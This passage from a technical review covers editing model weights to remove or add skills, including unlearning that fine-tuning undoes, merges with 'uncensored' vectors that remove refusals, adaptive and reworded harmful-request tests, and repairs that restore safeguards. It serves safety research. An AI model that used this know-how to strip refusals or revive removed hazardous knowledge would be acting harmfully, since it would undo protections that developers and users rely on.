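After 250 steps, the edited model succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while the model that had never learned the skill succeeded in none. An erased skill would have taken about as long to learn as a new one, so the rapid recovery suggests that the skill was masked. The edited model's internal activations on the drawer task also stayed close to those of the unedited model, with an average similarity of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers did not measure how similar two unrelated models would be, so this figure adds only weak evidence of masking.

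The test covered only one skill and one training run, and the starting model was a poor match for the edited one. The starting model had learned none of the ten tasks, whereas the edited model could still perform most of the other nine, so some of the edited model's head start may have come from a general ability to control the arm in this scene rather than from hidden knowledge of the middle drawer. The model retrained on the other nine tasks would have made a better comparison, because it had that general ability and had never practised the drawer task. The head start was also short, since the starting model had caught up by step 500.

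Anyone who has kept the vector can restore the skill without training. Adding the vector back at 32-bit precision returned every weight to exactly its original value.

### Identical answers from different weights

An experiment by Lee and colleagues on small language models avoids the problem with the comparison model. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a second model, called the oracle, on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until its outputs almost matched those of a model that had never seen Korean.

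When the researchers trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster at every learning rate they tried. The oracle was equally good at English, so general competence can't explain the difference. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random initial weights to copy the oracle, and it relearned about as slowly as the oracle. Something in the bilingual model's old weights must therefore have sped up relearning.

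Subtraction, which this experiment did not use, also starts from a model that has the unwanted skill and leaves most of the weights close to their original values. Even an edit that made the model behave exactly like one without the skill could leave the skill easy to recover.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that two models with the same outputs can diverge after a single training step. For example, suppose two models each output 1 for both of two inputs. Model A represents the inputs by separate features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and has last-layer weights (1, 1). Model B represents both inputs by the same feature, 1, and has a single last-layer weight of 1. In each model, one training step on the first input updates the last layer and raises that input's output to 1.1. In model A, only the first weight changes, so the second input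 still gives 1. In model B, the second input's output also rises to 1.1.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning restores what a model has unlearned

Model B also suggests how harmless training could bring back unwanted knowledge. If a model represents the new material and the suppressed material in similar ways, training it on one also changes its answers about the other.

The effect in language models can be large. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied two popular unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights. RMU trains the model so that its activations on the unwanted material point in a random direction. NPO treats unwanted answers as bad examples and trains the model away from them. Neither method subtracts a task vector.

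The table gives accuracy on hazardous biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, where a lower score means better unlearning. The third column averages accuracy over several points during fine-tuning on six unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics and sorting news articles by topic. The last column gives accuracy after training on 60 examples of the forgotten material. The rows marked "with invariance" use a remedy described below.

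| Method | After unlearning | During unrelated fine-tuning | After training on 60 forgotten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 63% | – |
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 64% |
| RMU with invariance | 32% | 35% | 46% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 63% |
| NPO with invariance | 44% | 44% | 50% |

RMU looked better than NPO immediately after unlearning, but fine-tuning on tasks unrelated to biology reversed most of its effect. In another test, NPO lowered the model's score for reproducing a set of news articles from 58.4 to 2.5. Fine-tuning on a common-sense reasoning task then raised it back to 57.3.

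Wang, Zhang and colleagues used task vectors to analyse the reversal. The weight change from NPO had a cosine of −0.92 with the weight change from ordinary fine-tuning of the original model, so the two pointed in almost opposite directions. Fine-tuning the unlearned model moved its weights partly back, with a cosine of −0.41 to the NPO change. On this account, the reversal occurs because fine-tuning incidentally undoes part of the weight change from unlearning. The robot audit gives reason for caution, because cosines there did not predict which skills an edit would damage.

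Whether fine-tuning restores forgotten material also depends on the training data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that the data's sentence structure matters more than its topic. Text with the same syntax as the forgotten material lies closer to it in the unlearned model's representations, and training on either moves the weights in much the same direction. This could explain some odd results, such as earlier work in which fine-tuning on chemistry restored knowledge of business.

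*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation that distinguishes between how often a model gives answers containing the unwanted knowledge and which of those answers it prefers. Unlearning may make such answers rare without changing the preferences among them. Related text can then make them more likely again, even if it contains none of the deleted examples. The explanation covers gradient ascent and NPO, but only for knowledge that the model acquired in fine-tuning, whereas much dangerous knowledge probably comes from pre-training.

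Image classifiers behave similarly. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (*From Dormant to Deleted*, 2025) made classifiers forget particular training images, which lowered accuracy on those images to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the remaining images restored accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100%. A model retrained without the forgotten images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning.

Across the methods that Siddiqui and colleagues tested, unlearning was more durable when it had moved the weights further from the original model. If the same is true of subtraction, developers face a trade-off, because a small edit protects the control tasks, as the robot results show, but may also be the easiest to undo.

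### Ways to make removal last

The remedy proposed by Wang, Zhang and colleagues adds a penalty during unlearning. Let D be an unrelated dataset, such as school mathematics problems, and let w be a number that multiplies the model's output. The training minimises

E_unlearn + c · (dE_D/dw)², with the derivative taken at w = 1

where E_unlearn is the usual unlearning objective, E_D is the model's error on D, and c sets the weight of the penalty. If changing w slightly would reduce the error on the mathematics problems, later training on them has a reason to move the model. The penalty makes this derivative small in advance, so that later fine-tuning should disturb the unlearning less.

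One dataset was enough for the penalty to work. A model trained with the penalty on school mathematics also kept its unlearning when the researchers fine-tuned it on news, film reviews and other tasks, and it learned those tasks about as well as before. Using three datasets in the penalty gave slightly worse results. A rival method that simulates later attacks during training made unlearning equally durable on Llama-3-8B, but took 7,442 minutes to train, compared with 118 for the penalty and 15 for NPO alone.

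The protection is weaker against someone who has the forgotten material. Sixty examples raised the score of the protected RMU model from 32% to 46%. Another defence, which trains the model so that small changes to its weights have little effect on its error, held the score to 40%.

Lee and colleagues take a more drastic approach. Since the remaining knowledge is in the old weights, they train a fresh network to copy the outputs of the unlearned model. The copy acquires the wanted behaviour and relearns the unwanted skill far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that never had it. But this costs a great deal of computation, so they also tried damaging the old weights without discarding them completely:

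θ_damaged = (1 − a)θ_unlearned + abN

Here N is random noise, b sets its scale, and a sets how far the weights move towards it. The researchers then train the damaged network to recover the unlearned model's outputs. More damage makes the removal more durable, but the repair takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the removal was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the computation. The unlearned models in these tests came from gradient difference and two other training methods. A developer could presumably start from a model edited by subtraction, but the copy would inherit any damage to the controls.

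A company that keeps its model on its own servers can take the easier option of repeating the removal after each round of fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. However, adding the stored weight change from the paper's own method to the fine-tuned model lowered its score on hazardous biology again. This worked even when the researchers had trained the model directly on the forgotten material. It is a form of weight arithmetic, although the stored change comes from an unlearning calculation rather than from fine-tuning on the unwanted behaviour. Repeating the removal does not affect copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

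### How close unlearned models come to retrained ones

*Unmerge*, which subtracts a calculated part of a task vector, compares its edited image classifiers with retrained ones on accuracy and other measures. One of these is an attack that tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data. On the forgotten images, the attack did about as well against the edited models as against the retrained ones. This is evidence about privacy, but a model could pass the test and still relearn the forgotten classes quickly.

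To examine what happens when training continues, Dolgova and colleagues made small image classifiers forget 20 of 100 classes using eight methods, none of which subtracts a task vector. They then compared each network's features with those of networks retrained without the 20 classes. Most methods scored well on standard unlearning measures, but none closely recovered the retrained networks' features. Some networks kept most of their original features, while others lost many of them without gaining those that retraining produces.

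To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers froze each network's features and trained a new last layer on the retained images plus half of the forgotten ones. The further a network's features were from those of a retrained network, the more the two networks' accuracy on the forgotten images differed. The retrained network's accuracy could be lower or higher, so a poor match did not always mean faster relearning.

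Lost features also made the networks less useful for new tasks. With a new last layer trained to identify flowers, the retrained networks reached 90.3% accuracy, while those from the eight methods reached between 75.5% and 89.7%. Of the eight, the method with the best flower score had hardly changed the original features, so it had preserved the classes it was meant to forget along with useful knowledge. Putting missing features back into networks made by one of the weaker methods restored most of the lost accuracy, but adding random features did not.

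Matching a retrained model can require learning something new. In a simple example by Dolgova and colleagues, one cue predicts the right answer for all of the data. A second cue predicts it for most of the data but points the wrong way in a small group, strongly enough that the cue has no predictive value overall. A model trained on all the data learns only the first cue, while a model trained without the small group relies mainly on the second. Removing the group's influence from the first model therefore means teaching it the second cue, and gradient ascent can take almost as long to do this as retraining.

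A developer who only wants to remove a dangerous skill does not need to reproduce these features, as long as the edit erases the skill. They matter more to someone who is legally required to delete data and must show that the model behaves as though it had never been trained on that data.

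## Experiments that add skills or restore safeguards

Addition, like subtraction, can harm abilities a developer wants to keep. The first experiments on addition mainly measured the skills a model gained. Researchers have since found that some models with added skills answer harmful requests more often, and have tried to repair the damage by editing the weights again.

### Adding image and language tasks

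In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues added to CLIP the vectors for the same eight image tasks that they had used in their subtraction experiments. They compared each combined model's accuracy on each task with that of a specialist, a copy of CLIP fine-tuned on that task alone. Models made from two vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. The best model made from all eight vectors kept 91.2%.

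These figures cover only the tasks that the vectors encode, and fine-tuning can damage other abilities. In the smallest CLIP model, fine-tuning on one task lowered ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to an average of 48.2%. In the largest, accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 72.6%.

Adding vectors from other people's models slightly improved performance on language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned the language model T5-base on four text-classification tasks, then tried adding vectors from 427 compatible models on a public website. Using the best vector for each task raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

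The analogy between Amazon and Yelp reviews also gave modest gains. In the smallest T5 model, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored 88.6% on Yelp reviews, and the analogy raised this to 89.9%. Training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 91.1%. In the largest model, the analogy added only 0.1 points.

### Writing a skill directly into the weights

In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT showed that a general-purpose language model can sometimes work out another network's weights without any training. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the game Breakout, in one reply and without running any code. The network scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of ordinary training.

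The MIT team also edited an existing language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that changing 0.016% of the model's weights raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small edit probably released an ability the model already had. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) give the example of a model that gets stuck repeating itself and shows its existing mathematical skill once the loop is fixed. They treat adding complex knowledge that a model never learned as infeasible.

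Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared writing weights directly with fine-tuning. They gave four leading language models, the editors, 16 examples of a simple task, such as naming a word's opposite or a country's capital, and access to the weights of the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. The goal was to edit those weights so that the small model could do the task with no examples in its prompt. Each editor could run the small model up to 50 times but could not train it.

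Before editing, the small model averaged 0.3% without examples and 89.3% with all 16 examples in the prompt. The finished edits averaged between 88.5% and 93.0% without examples, depending on the editor, while four kinds of fine-tuning on the same examples averaged 86.5–88.2%. With unfinished attempts included, the editors' averages ranged from 80.5% to 92.6%. The editors had an advantage because they knew the tasks and often wrote extra examples. When GPT-6 Astra could use only the 16 examples, its average fell from 92.6% to 81.0%.

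Many of the edits work like a switch. Examples in a prompt shift the model's activations in a particular direction, and an editor can measure that shift, v, and store it in the weights. The editor then sets other weights to detect a pattern, k, that marks the prompt's format. For an input x, the edited unit adds about v when k·x is close to 1, and about (k·x)²v, which is almost nothing, when k·x is close to 0. The result is similar to activation steering, except that the shift is permanent and applies only to prompts in the right format.

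This selectivity helps explain why small edits did so little harm to general language modelling. Skianis and Likas checked all the models they edited and counted how often perplexity on ordinary text rose by more than 5%.

| Weights changed | Number of edits | Edits that raised perplexity by more than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 | 44 | 0 |
| 100,000 to 10 million | 41 | 4 |
| More than 10 million | 14 | 5 |

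The worst edits severely damaged the models. One taught Llama-3.2-1B to add seven to any number with perfect accuracy, but raised its perplexity from 12.9 to 270. Another, which ran out of time, taught Qwen2.5-14B to name the last letter of a word correctly 99% of the time, but raised its perplexity from 4.8 to more than 10,000. Both edits would have passed a test of the new skill alone.

Perplexity also didn't reflect some of the damage. Across 16 edits by Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the small model's accuracy on the other five tasks fell by an average of 13 points when prompts included examples, but only two of these edits raised perplexity by more than a point.

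The new skills also depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers rephrased the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy after edits by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell to 13%, while the unedited model given examples still reached 89%. Telling an editor that four wordings would count toward the score raised average accuracy on those four from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on five other wordings was only about 21%.

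The unedited model could already do these tasks when given examples, so most of the edits changed its default behavior rather than its abilities. One of the exceptions was an edit that made Qwen2.5-7B count the letters in a word. The editor wrote the length of every token in the vocabulary into the weights, and the edited model answered every test question correctly, compared with 85.7% for the original when given examples.

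Repairing a language model is harder when the editor has less freedom to experiment. *WeightBench* strictly limits how often an editor can run the network, and for some tasks forbids it. It multiplies the improvement by e^(−2.23D), where D is the drop in control benchmark scores, so a 10-point drop removes a fifth of the score. Out of a maximum of 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.829 for writing small networks from scratch and 0.404 for repairing existing ones. No editor's repairs came close to those fitted by gradient steps. The scores are lower bounds, because a run that the monitoring software flags for breaking the rules gets zero until someone reviews it.

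### How added skills affect refusals

Many of the models people add skills to are chat models with safety training. In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues found that merging skill models into a safety-trained model without further precautions made it less safe. In *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), Ma, Shi and colleagues examined when this happens by building 120 merged models from three chat models, two task vectors, four merging methods and five values of λ.

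One vector came from fine-tuning on mathematics and the other from an "uncensored" model, a public copy whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse. The researchers gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic classifiers both classified it as harmful. The table gives the share of harmful answers after plain addition with λ = 0.6.

| Chat model | Before merging | With mathematics vector | With uncensored vector |
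|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 10.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.7% | 30.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 65.0% | 59.0% |

In Qwen and Llama, which had stronger safety training, the mathematics vector did not increase harmful answers at any strength. The apparent improvement in safety is largely a scoring error, mostly on requests to reproduce copyrighted text. In Mistral, which was already much less safe, the mathematics vector increased harmful answers about as much as the uncensored vector did.

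The merging method hardly mattered. At any given strength, the results for averaging, plain addition, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES were within 3.5 points of each other. Developers therefore can't expect to protect refusals by switching between these methods.

Adding a vector for a harmless skill can make even a model with strong safety training less safe. When Ma and colleagues added a vector from general instruction-following data to Qwen, the share of harmful answers rose from 20% to 28%. A programming vector raised it to only 24%. The main experiment tested only one ordinary skill, mathematics, which may be unusually safe to add.

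### Equal on static tests, different on adaptive ones

All of those figures come from a static test, which uses the same requests for every model. Ma and colleagues also ran an adaptive test on 50 of the requests. After the mathematics merge, Qwen gave harmful answers to 10% of requests on the static test and 28% on the adaptive one, while Llama did so for 6% and 12%. With a larger search budget, the gap widened to 40% for Qwen and 12% for Llama.

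Qwen was already vulnerable before the merge, when 48% of its answers on the adaptive test were harmful, compared with 22% of Llama's. The two models had looked similarly safe on the static test. Mistral did about equally badly on both kinds of test.

A further test covered more models and used several fixed rewordings of each request, which made it tougher than asking once but not fully adaptive. The table compares models before and after the mathematics merge.

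| Chat model | Static, before | Reworded, before | Static, after | Reworded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 76% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 54% | 14% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 64% | 2% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 16% | 14% | 14% |

Gemma looked the safest on the static test, but it gave harmful answers to most of the reworded requests, both before and after merging. In Gemma and the smaller Qwen model, the weakness was clearly there before merging. The larger Qwen model got worse by 16 percentage points after merging, but that is a difference of only eight requests out of 50.

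Merging can also weaken a model's existing robustness. Adding the uncensored vector to Phi-4-mini raised its rate on the reworded requests from 16% to 72%.

The tougher tests sometimes gave different results. The merged Gemma model gave harmful answers to 60% of the reworded requests but only 4% in the adaptive test, so a low score on one tough test is weak evidence of safety. Ma and colleagues had planned to report a general gap between static and adaptive results if the gap averaged more than 15 points. The gap averaged about 20 points for Qwen, 3 for Llama and 1 for Mistral, so they concluded that static results do not predict adaptive ones.

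### Merging back towards the base model

Instruction tuning, which turns a pre-trained model into a chat model, often makes the model overconfident, so developers sometimes want to undo part of the tuning. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tried to correct the overconfidence by merging chat models with the pre-trained models they came from, which is roughly the same as subtracting part of the instruction-tuning vector from the chat model.

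The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. A higher toxicity safety score is better. The last column gives accuracy on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, where lower is safer.

| Weight of the chat model | Instructions followed | Calibration error | Toxicity safety | Hazardous knowledge |
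|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 19.4% | 0.02 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 0.27 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 55.5% | 0.35 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 76.2% | 0.43 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (chat model) | 77.1% | 0.53 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

Moving the weights a tenth of the way towards the base model lowered the toxicity safety score by 28 points, though the model still followed instructions almost as well. Qwen2.5-7B's score also fell sharply, from 82.8 to 58.1. A developer who checked only calibration and instruction following would have considered this a good merge.

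Hazardous knowledge barely changed, because instruction tuning had hardly affected it. The base and chat versions of Gemma differed by only 0.2 points on this measure. This fits the idea that much safety training changes a model's willingness to answer but not its knowledge.

Hu and colleagues say that no merged model was less safe than its base model, which anyone can already download, but their results for Qwen include small exceptions. All nine merges scored below the base model's 60.3 for toxicity safety, and one scored higher for hazardous knowledge, at 62.5 compared with 60.8. A merged model's safety evidently need not fall between those of the two models combined to make it.

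Strengthening the instruction-tuning vector did not help either. The share of instructions followed fell from 75.4% at 1.1 times the vector's normal strength to 10.3% at twice its normal strength.

### Adding a safety vector

If fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, a developer can try to restore them by adding a safety vector. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria proposed this in 2024 in a method called RESTA. The developer starts with a safety-trained model, makes a copy that complies with harmful requests, and subtracts the copy's weights from the original's:

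θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + λ(θ_safe − θ_unsafe)

This is the same calculation that made GPT-2 less toxic, except that the vector comes from one model and is used to repair another, which has since learned a new skill. Once the vector exists, the repair takes no further training, and developers can reuse it on other models fine-tuned from the same original.

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) point out in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* that someone has to create an unsafe model, and that the vector can cover only the kinds of harm in that model's training data. They also note that adding the whole vector changes many weights unrelated to safety, which can reduce the model's skills. According to Ma and colleagues, the evidence for RESTA comes from static tests on a narrow range of models and skills.

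Hammoud and colleagues instead generated artificial safety data and used them to choose how to combine the models, so that the merge had to preserve refusals as well as skills. The developer has to repeat this optimisation for every new merge.

### Removing the part of a vector that affects safety

Another approach changes the skill vector before adding it. Ma and colleagues subtracted the weights of an uncensored copy from those of the original chat model, which gives a safety vector without the need to train an unsafe model. In each layer, they found the few output directions in which this safety vector acts most strongly. They then removed those directions from the skill vector. If there is one such direction, s, with length 1, the edit to a layer becomes

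W_new = W + λ(τ − ssᵀτ)

Suppose the safety direction s is (0.6, 0.8), and for some input the skill vector shifts the layer's output by (1, 0). The part of this shift along s is (0.36, 0.48). Removing it leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to s. The model keeps most of the new skill's effect, but the edit no longer moves the output along s.

The researchers first checked that these directions affect refusals. Removing the strongest one from Qwen's weights raised its rate of harmful answers from 20% to 64%, while its arithmetic and general knowledge scores each fell by only a point. They then used the projection to repair merges with the uncensored vector.

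| Chat model | Static: before merging | Merged | Repaired | Adaptive: before merging | Merged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 46% | 18% | 48% | 54% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 31% | 18% | 22% | 34% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 59% | 48% | 50% | 68% | 66% |

On the static test, all three models returned to about their original level of safety, and their arithmetic scores stayed within two points of the unrepaired merges' scores. Adding less of the uncensored vector instead worked less well, and at λ = 0.2, 26% of Qwen's answers were still harmful.

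The adaptive results are less convincing. Mistral hardly improved, and Qwen's improvement did not appear in the test with reworded requests. Qwen scored 76% on that test before merging, 72% after merging and 76% after the repair. The projection can remove damage that a merge adds along the safety directions, but it can't fix a weakness the chat model already had.

The main test was easy because the uncensored model in the merge had also supplied the safety directions, and 99% of its vector lay along them. For other uncensored models, the repair worked only partly or failed. It lowered Qwen's static rate from 62% to 42% when the model's vector had a 32% overlap with the safety directions, and from 47% to 45% when the overlap was only 0.1%.

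A developer therefore can't use the overlap as a general test of whether a vector is safe to add. Vectors for mathematics, programming, medicine, finance and law all had an overlap of about 0.1%, but so did a vector from one of the most effective uncensored models. The general instruction-following vector had an overlap of 3.4%, and the projection did not reduce the harm it caused. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that testing the model that supplies the vector is a more sensitive check.

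### Leaving out whole layers

SafeMERGE, a method by Djuhera and colleagues, selects layers instead of directions. If a layer's change appears to harm safety, the method uses the safety-trained model's version of that layer. Otherwise, it keeps the change to add the new skill.

Ma and colleagues tested a version of SafeMERGE on the merge of Qwen with the uncensored vector. This version discarded the changes to 57 of the model's 339 weight arrays. Harmful answers on the static test fell from 46% to about 17%, and the arithmetic score was 81%, against 80% for the unrepaired merge. These results are almost the same as those from projection.

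The adaptive rate was 24%, compared with 36% for projection, but with only 50 requests this difference could easily be due to chance. On the reworded requests, the two methods scored 74% and 76%, about the same as Qwen before any merging. Discarding whole arrays should do more harm to skills when a useful change and a harmful one fall in the same array. This test was unlikely to show such harm, because the vector mainly removed refusals and added no new skill that could be lost.

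### Combining helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Merging can also combine several kinds of safety training. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of a chat model on human or automated judgements about which of two answers is better. One copy learned from judgements about helpfulness, one from judgements about honesty, one from judgements about harmlessness, and the other two from combinations of these. They then compared merging the copies with training one model on all the data.

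The goals of harmlessness and honesty can conflict. Training Mistral-7B for harmlessness alone raised its score on Salad-Bench, a safety benchmark, from 78.07 to 85.43, but lowered its honesty score from 62.17 to 59.00.

The researchers' own merging method, RESM, splits each layer's task vector into separate directions and makes the directions from different copies orthogonal. It then gives more influence to copies with unusually large weight changes in that layer, on the theory that small changes are mostly noise. If these large changes add up to 6 in one copy and 2 in another, the first copy gets 75% of the influence and the second gets 25%. The number of directions RESM keeps depends on how many of the layer's weights barely changed.

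For Llama-3-8B, Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 14.97% across the three goals, compared with 10.16% for the best method of mixing the training data. Most of this gain comes from one benchmark.

| Llama-3-8B | Original | Best data mixture | RESM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (average) | 58.79 | 60.35 | 59.62 |
| Honesty | 53.50 | 55.60 | 58.20 |
| Harmlessness: Salad-Bench | 91.16 | 92.10 | 89.92 |
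| Harmlessness: OR-Bench | 26.97 | 50.11 | 69.27 |

OR-Bench measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The merged model was therefore much less overcautious, but its score on Salad-Bench, the safety benchmark, fell slightly. If Salad-Bench were the only measure of harmlessness, the average gains would be about 2.9% for RESM and 2.5% for the data mixture, and merging would lose almost all of its advantage.

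The results for Mistral were more balanced. RESM raised the Salad-Bench score from 78.07 to 84.25 and the OR-Bench score from 74.68 to 80.25. Helpfulness rose from 41.70 to 43.15, while honesty fell slightly, from 62.17 to 61.50. The average gain was 3.36%, compared with 1.53% for the best data mixture.

Merging needs no training, but someone must first train all five copies. Developers who already have such copies benefit most, since they can try different combinations without retraining.

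### Carrying safeguards into other languages

Safety training is mostly in English, and models often refuse less reliably in other languages. Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, gave unsafe answers to 6 of 313 harmful requests in English and 110 of the same requests in Bengali. Liang and colleagues tried to transfer the English safeguards to other languages with a single calculated weight change instead of a task vector.

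They first looked for "safety neurons", the units in a network whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages, but it worked less well where the language relied on different neurons. The researchers therefore calculated a change, ΔW, to the weights leading into the safety neurons, by minimising

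‖HΔW − D‖² + γ‖SΔW‖² + β‖ΔW‖²

H contains the layer's inputs for harmful requests in the other language, and S contains its inputs for harmless requests. D is the difference between the neurons' responses to those harmful requests and to the same requests in English. The first term makes the responses more like the English ones, the second limits the effect on harmless requests, and the third keeps the edit small. They also restricted ΔW to a small number of directions to avoid fitting quirks of the few examples they used.

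The table shows how many of the 313 requests received unsafe answers before and after the edit.

| Language | Llama-3.2-3B: before | After | Qwen2.5-7B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Chinese | 9 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Vietnamese | 10 | 2 | 21 | 6 |
| Japanese | 79 | 34 | 39 | 9 |
| Bengali | 110 | 65 | 98 | 60 |
| Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 48 | 24 |

The edit improved safety in most languages, but Bengali remained far less safe than English in both models. Hebrew became slightly less safe in Llama-3.2-3B and in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, where unsafe answers rose from 109 to 115. The requests were machine translations, and a single automatic classifier judged the answers. The test was also static, so it did not measure how the edited models would do against a tester who adapts.

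Scores in multilingual arithmetic and general knowledge changed by less than half a point for the two models in the table. Other models lost more, with arithmetic falling from 27.53% to 25.13% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and general knowledge from 47.18% to 44.87% in Qwen2.5-3B.

Further training can still do better than a weight edit if suitable data are available. In Qwen2.5-7B, a training method called MPO reduced the number of unsafe answers in Bengali from 98 to 25, and adding the weight edit reduced it to 11. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the edit alone left 65 unsafe answers in Bengali, compared with 91 for MPO.

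The calculation is quick, but its results depend heavily on the examples used. In Llama-3.2-1B, the normal edit reduced unsafe answers from 28.27% to 17.53% and left the arithmetic score almost unchanged at 18.36%. Using only one of the two sets of reference examples raised unsafe answers to 68.57% and lowered the arithmetic score to 0.11%.

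## How an edited model should be evaluated

Several edits described so far looked successful until someone tested them further. One lowered a chat model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark by only four points but removed nearly all of its arithmetic ability. Another disabled a robot skill, but the skill came back after brief retraining. An evaluator can avoid many such surprises by making the main decisions about the evaluation before seeing any results.

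### Before the edit

The evaluator should first write down the claim to be tested. A claim about capability, such as "the model cannot write working malware", needs much harder tests than a claim about tendency, such as "the model rarely insults users". The plan should also name the target, the controls, the scores that would count as success and the number of trials. Otherwise someone can pick the controls after seeing which ones the edit left intact. Wang and colleagues, for example, set their 20% threshold for suppressing a robot skill before their analysis.

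The model has to show the target behaviour before the edit. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that results are distorted when the target doesn't match what the model had learned. In the robot audit, OpenVLA-7B completed one candidate task in only 10% of attempts before any edit, so Wang and colleagues did not count its later failure as suppression.

Control questions should also be tested on the model before it is edited. Researchers who edit single facts often look for side effects with unrelated questions from a dataset called ZsRE. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited Llama-3-8B model on 2,000 of these questions, and its answers matched the dataset's on only about 33%. A wrong answer to one of the remaining questions after an edit is not evidence of damage, because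 the model's answer already differed from the dataset's before the edit. A good set of controls includes items closely related to the target, where theory predicts the most harm, as well as tests of unrelated skills and of refusals of harmful requests.

### Choosing λ and comparing models

A developer who tries many values of λ and reports the best score from the same data will probably overstate the model's performance, because the best score is partly due to luck. Developers should therefore choose λ on one dataset and report results on another. Wang and colleagues chose λ using 20 starting positions for each robot task and reported results on 20 others.

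The second dataset should include examples of the target that were not used in the edit. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, criticise benchmarks for models that handle both images and text because the benchmarks lack such examples. Without them, a model that has forgotten a few particular pictures looks the same as one that has forgotten the whole concept. They also object to running every method with the same training settings, because those settings can suit some methods better than others.

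The edited model should be compared with three others. The unedited model provides the baseline. The unedited model with a random vector of the same size added to its weights shows how much of the change any edit of that size would have caused. A model retrained without the target, if the developer can afford one, shows whether the losses on the controls were avoidable.

Sweeping λ, the coefficient that scales the edit, distinguishes a selective effect from general damage. If the edit is selective, the target score falls over some range of values while the control scores stay about the same. If the target and control scores fall together, a target score of zero is evidence only of general damage.

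Accuracy on the controls can miss smaller changes, so Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model's output probabilities directly with the unedited model's. The simplest measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the probability that the unedited model gives to each possible next token and q is the edited model's probability for the same token. Suppose the unedited model gives two answers 60% and 40%, and the edited model gives them 90% and 10%. Both prefer the same answer, so accuracy hasn't changed, but the divergence is 0.31 rather than zero. The measure detects change of any kind, including improvement, so someone still has to judge whether the change matters.

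The evaluator should report the lowest control score as well as the mean. An average of 90% could mean that ten skills each lost a tenth of their performance, or that one was destroyed and the other nine were intact. However, the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. If nine skills each have a true success rate of 80% and are tested over 20 trials, at least one will score 65% or lower more than half the time. A fair comparison is the unedited model's lowest control score, measured over the same number of trials.

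### Lessons from fact editing

The measured success of edits to single facts can depend heavily on how they are tested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) re-examined six editing methods that had succeeded about 96% of the time in earlier tests. On an edited Llama-2-7B, their average success rate under realistic conditions was 38.5%. The new questions were somewhat harder, but this explains little of the gap, because changing only the test conditions on the older ZsRE questions lowered the average across three models from 95.6% to 43.8%.

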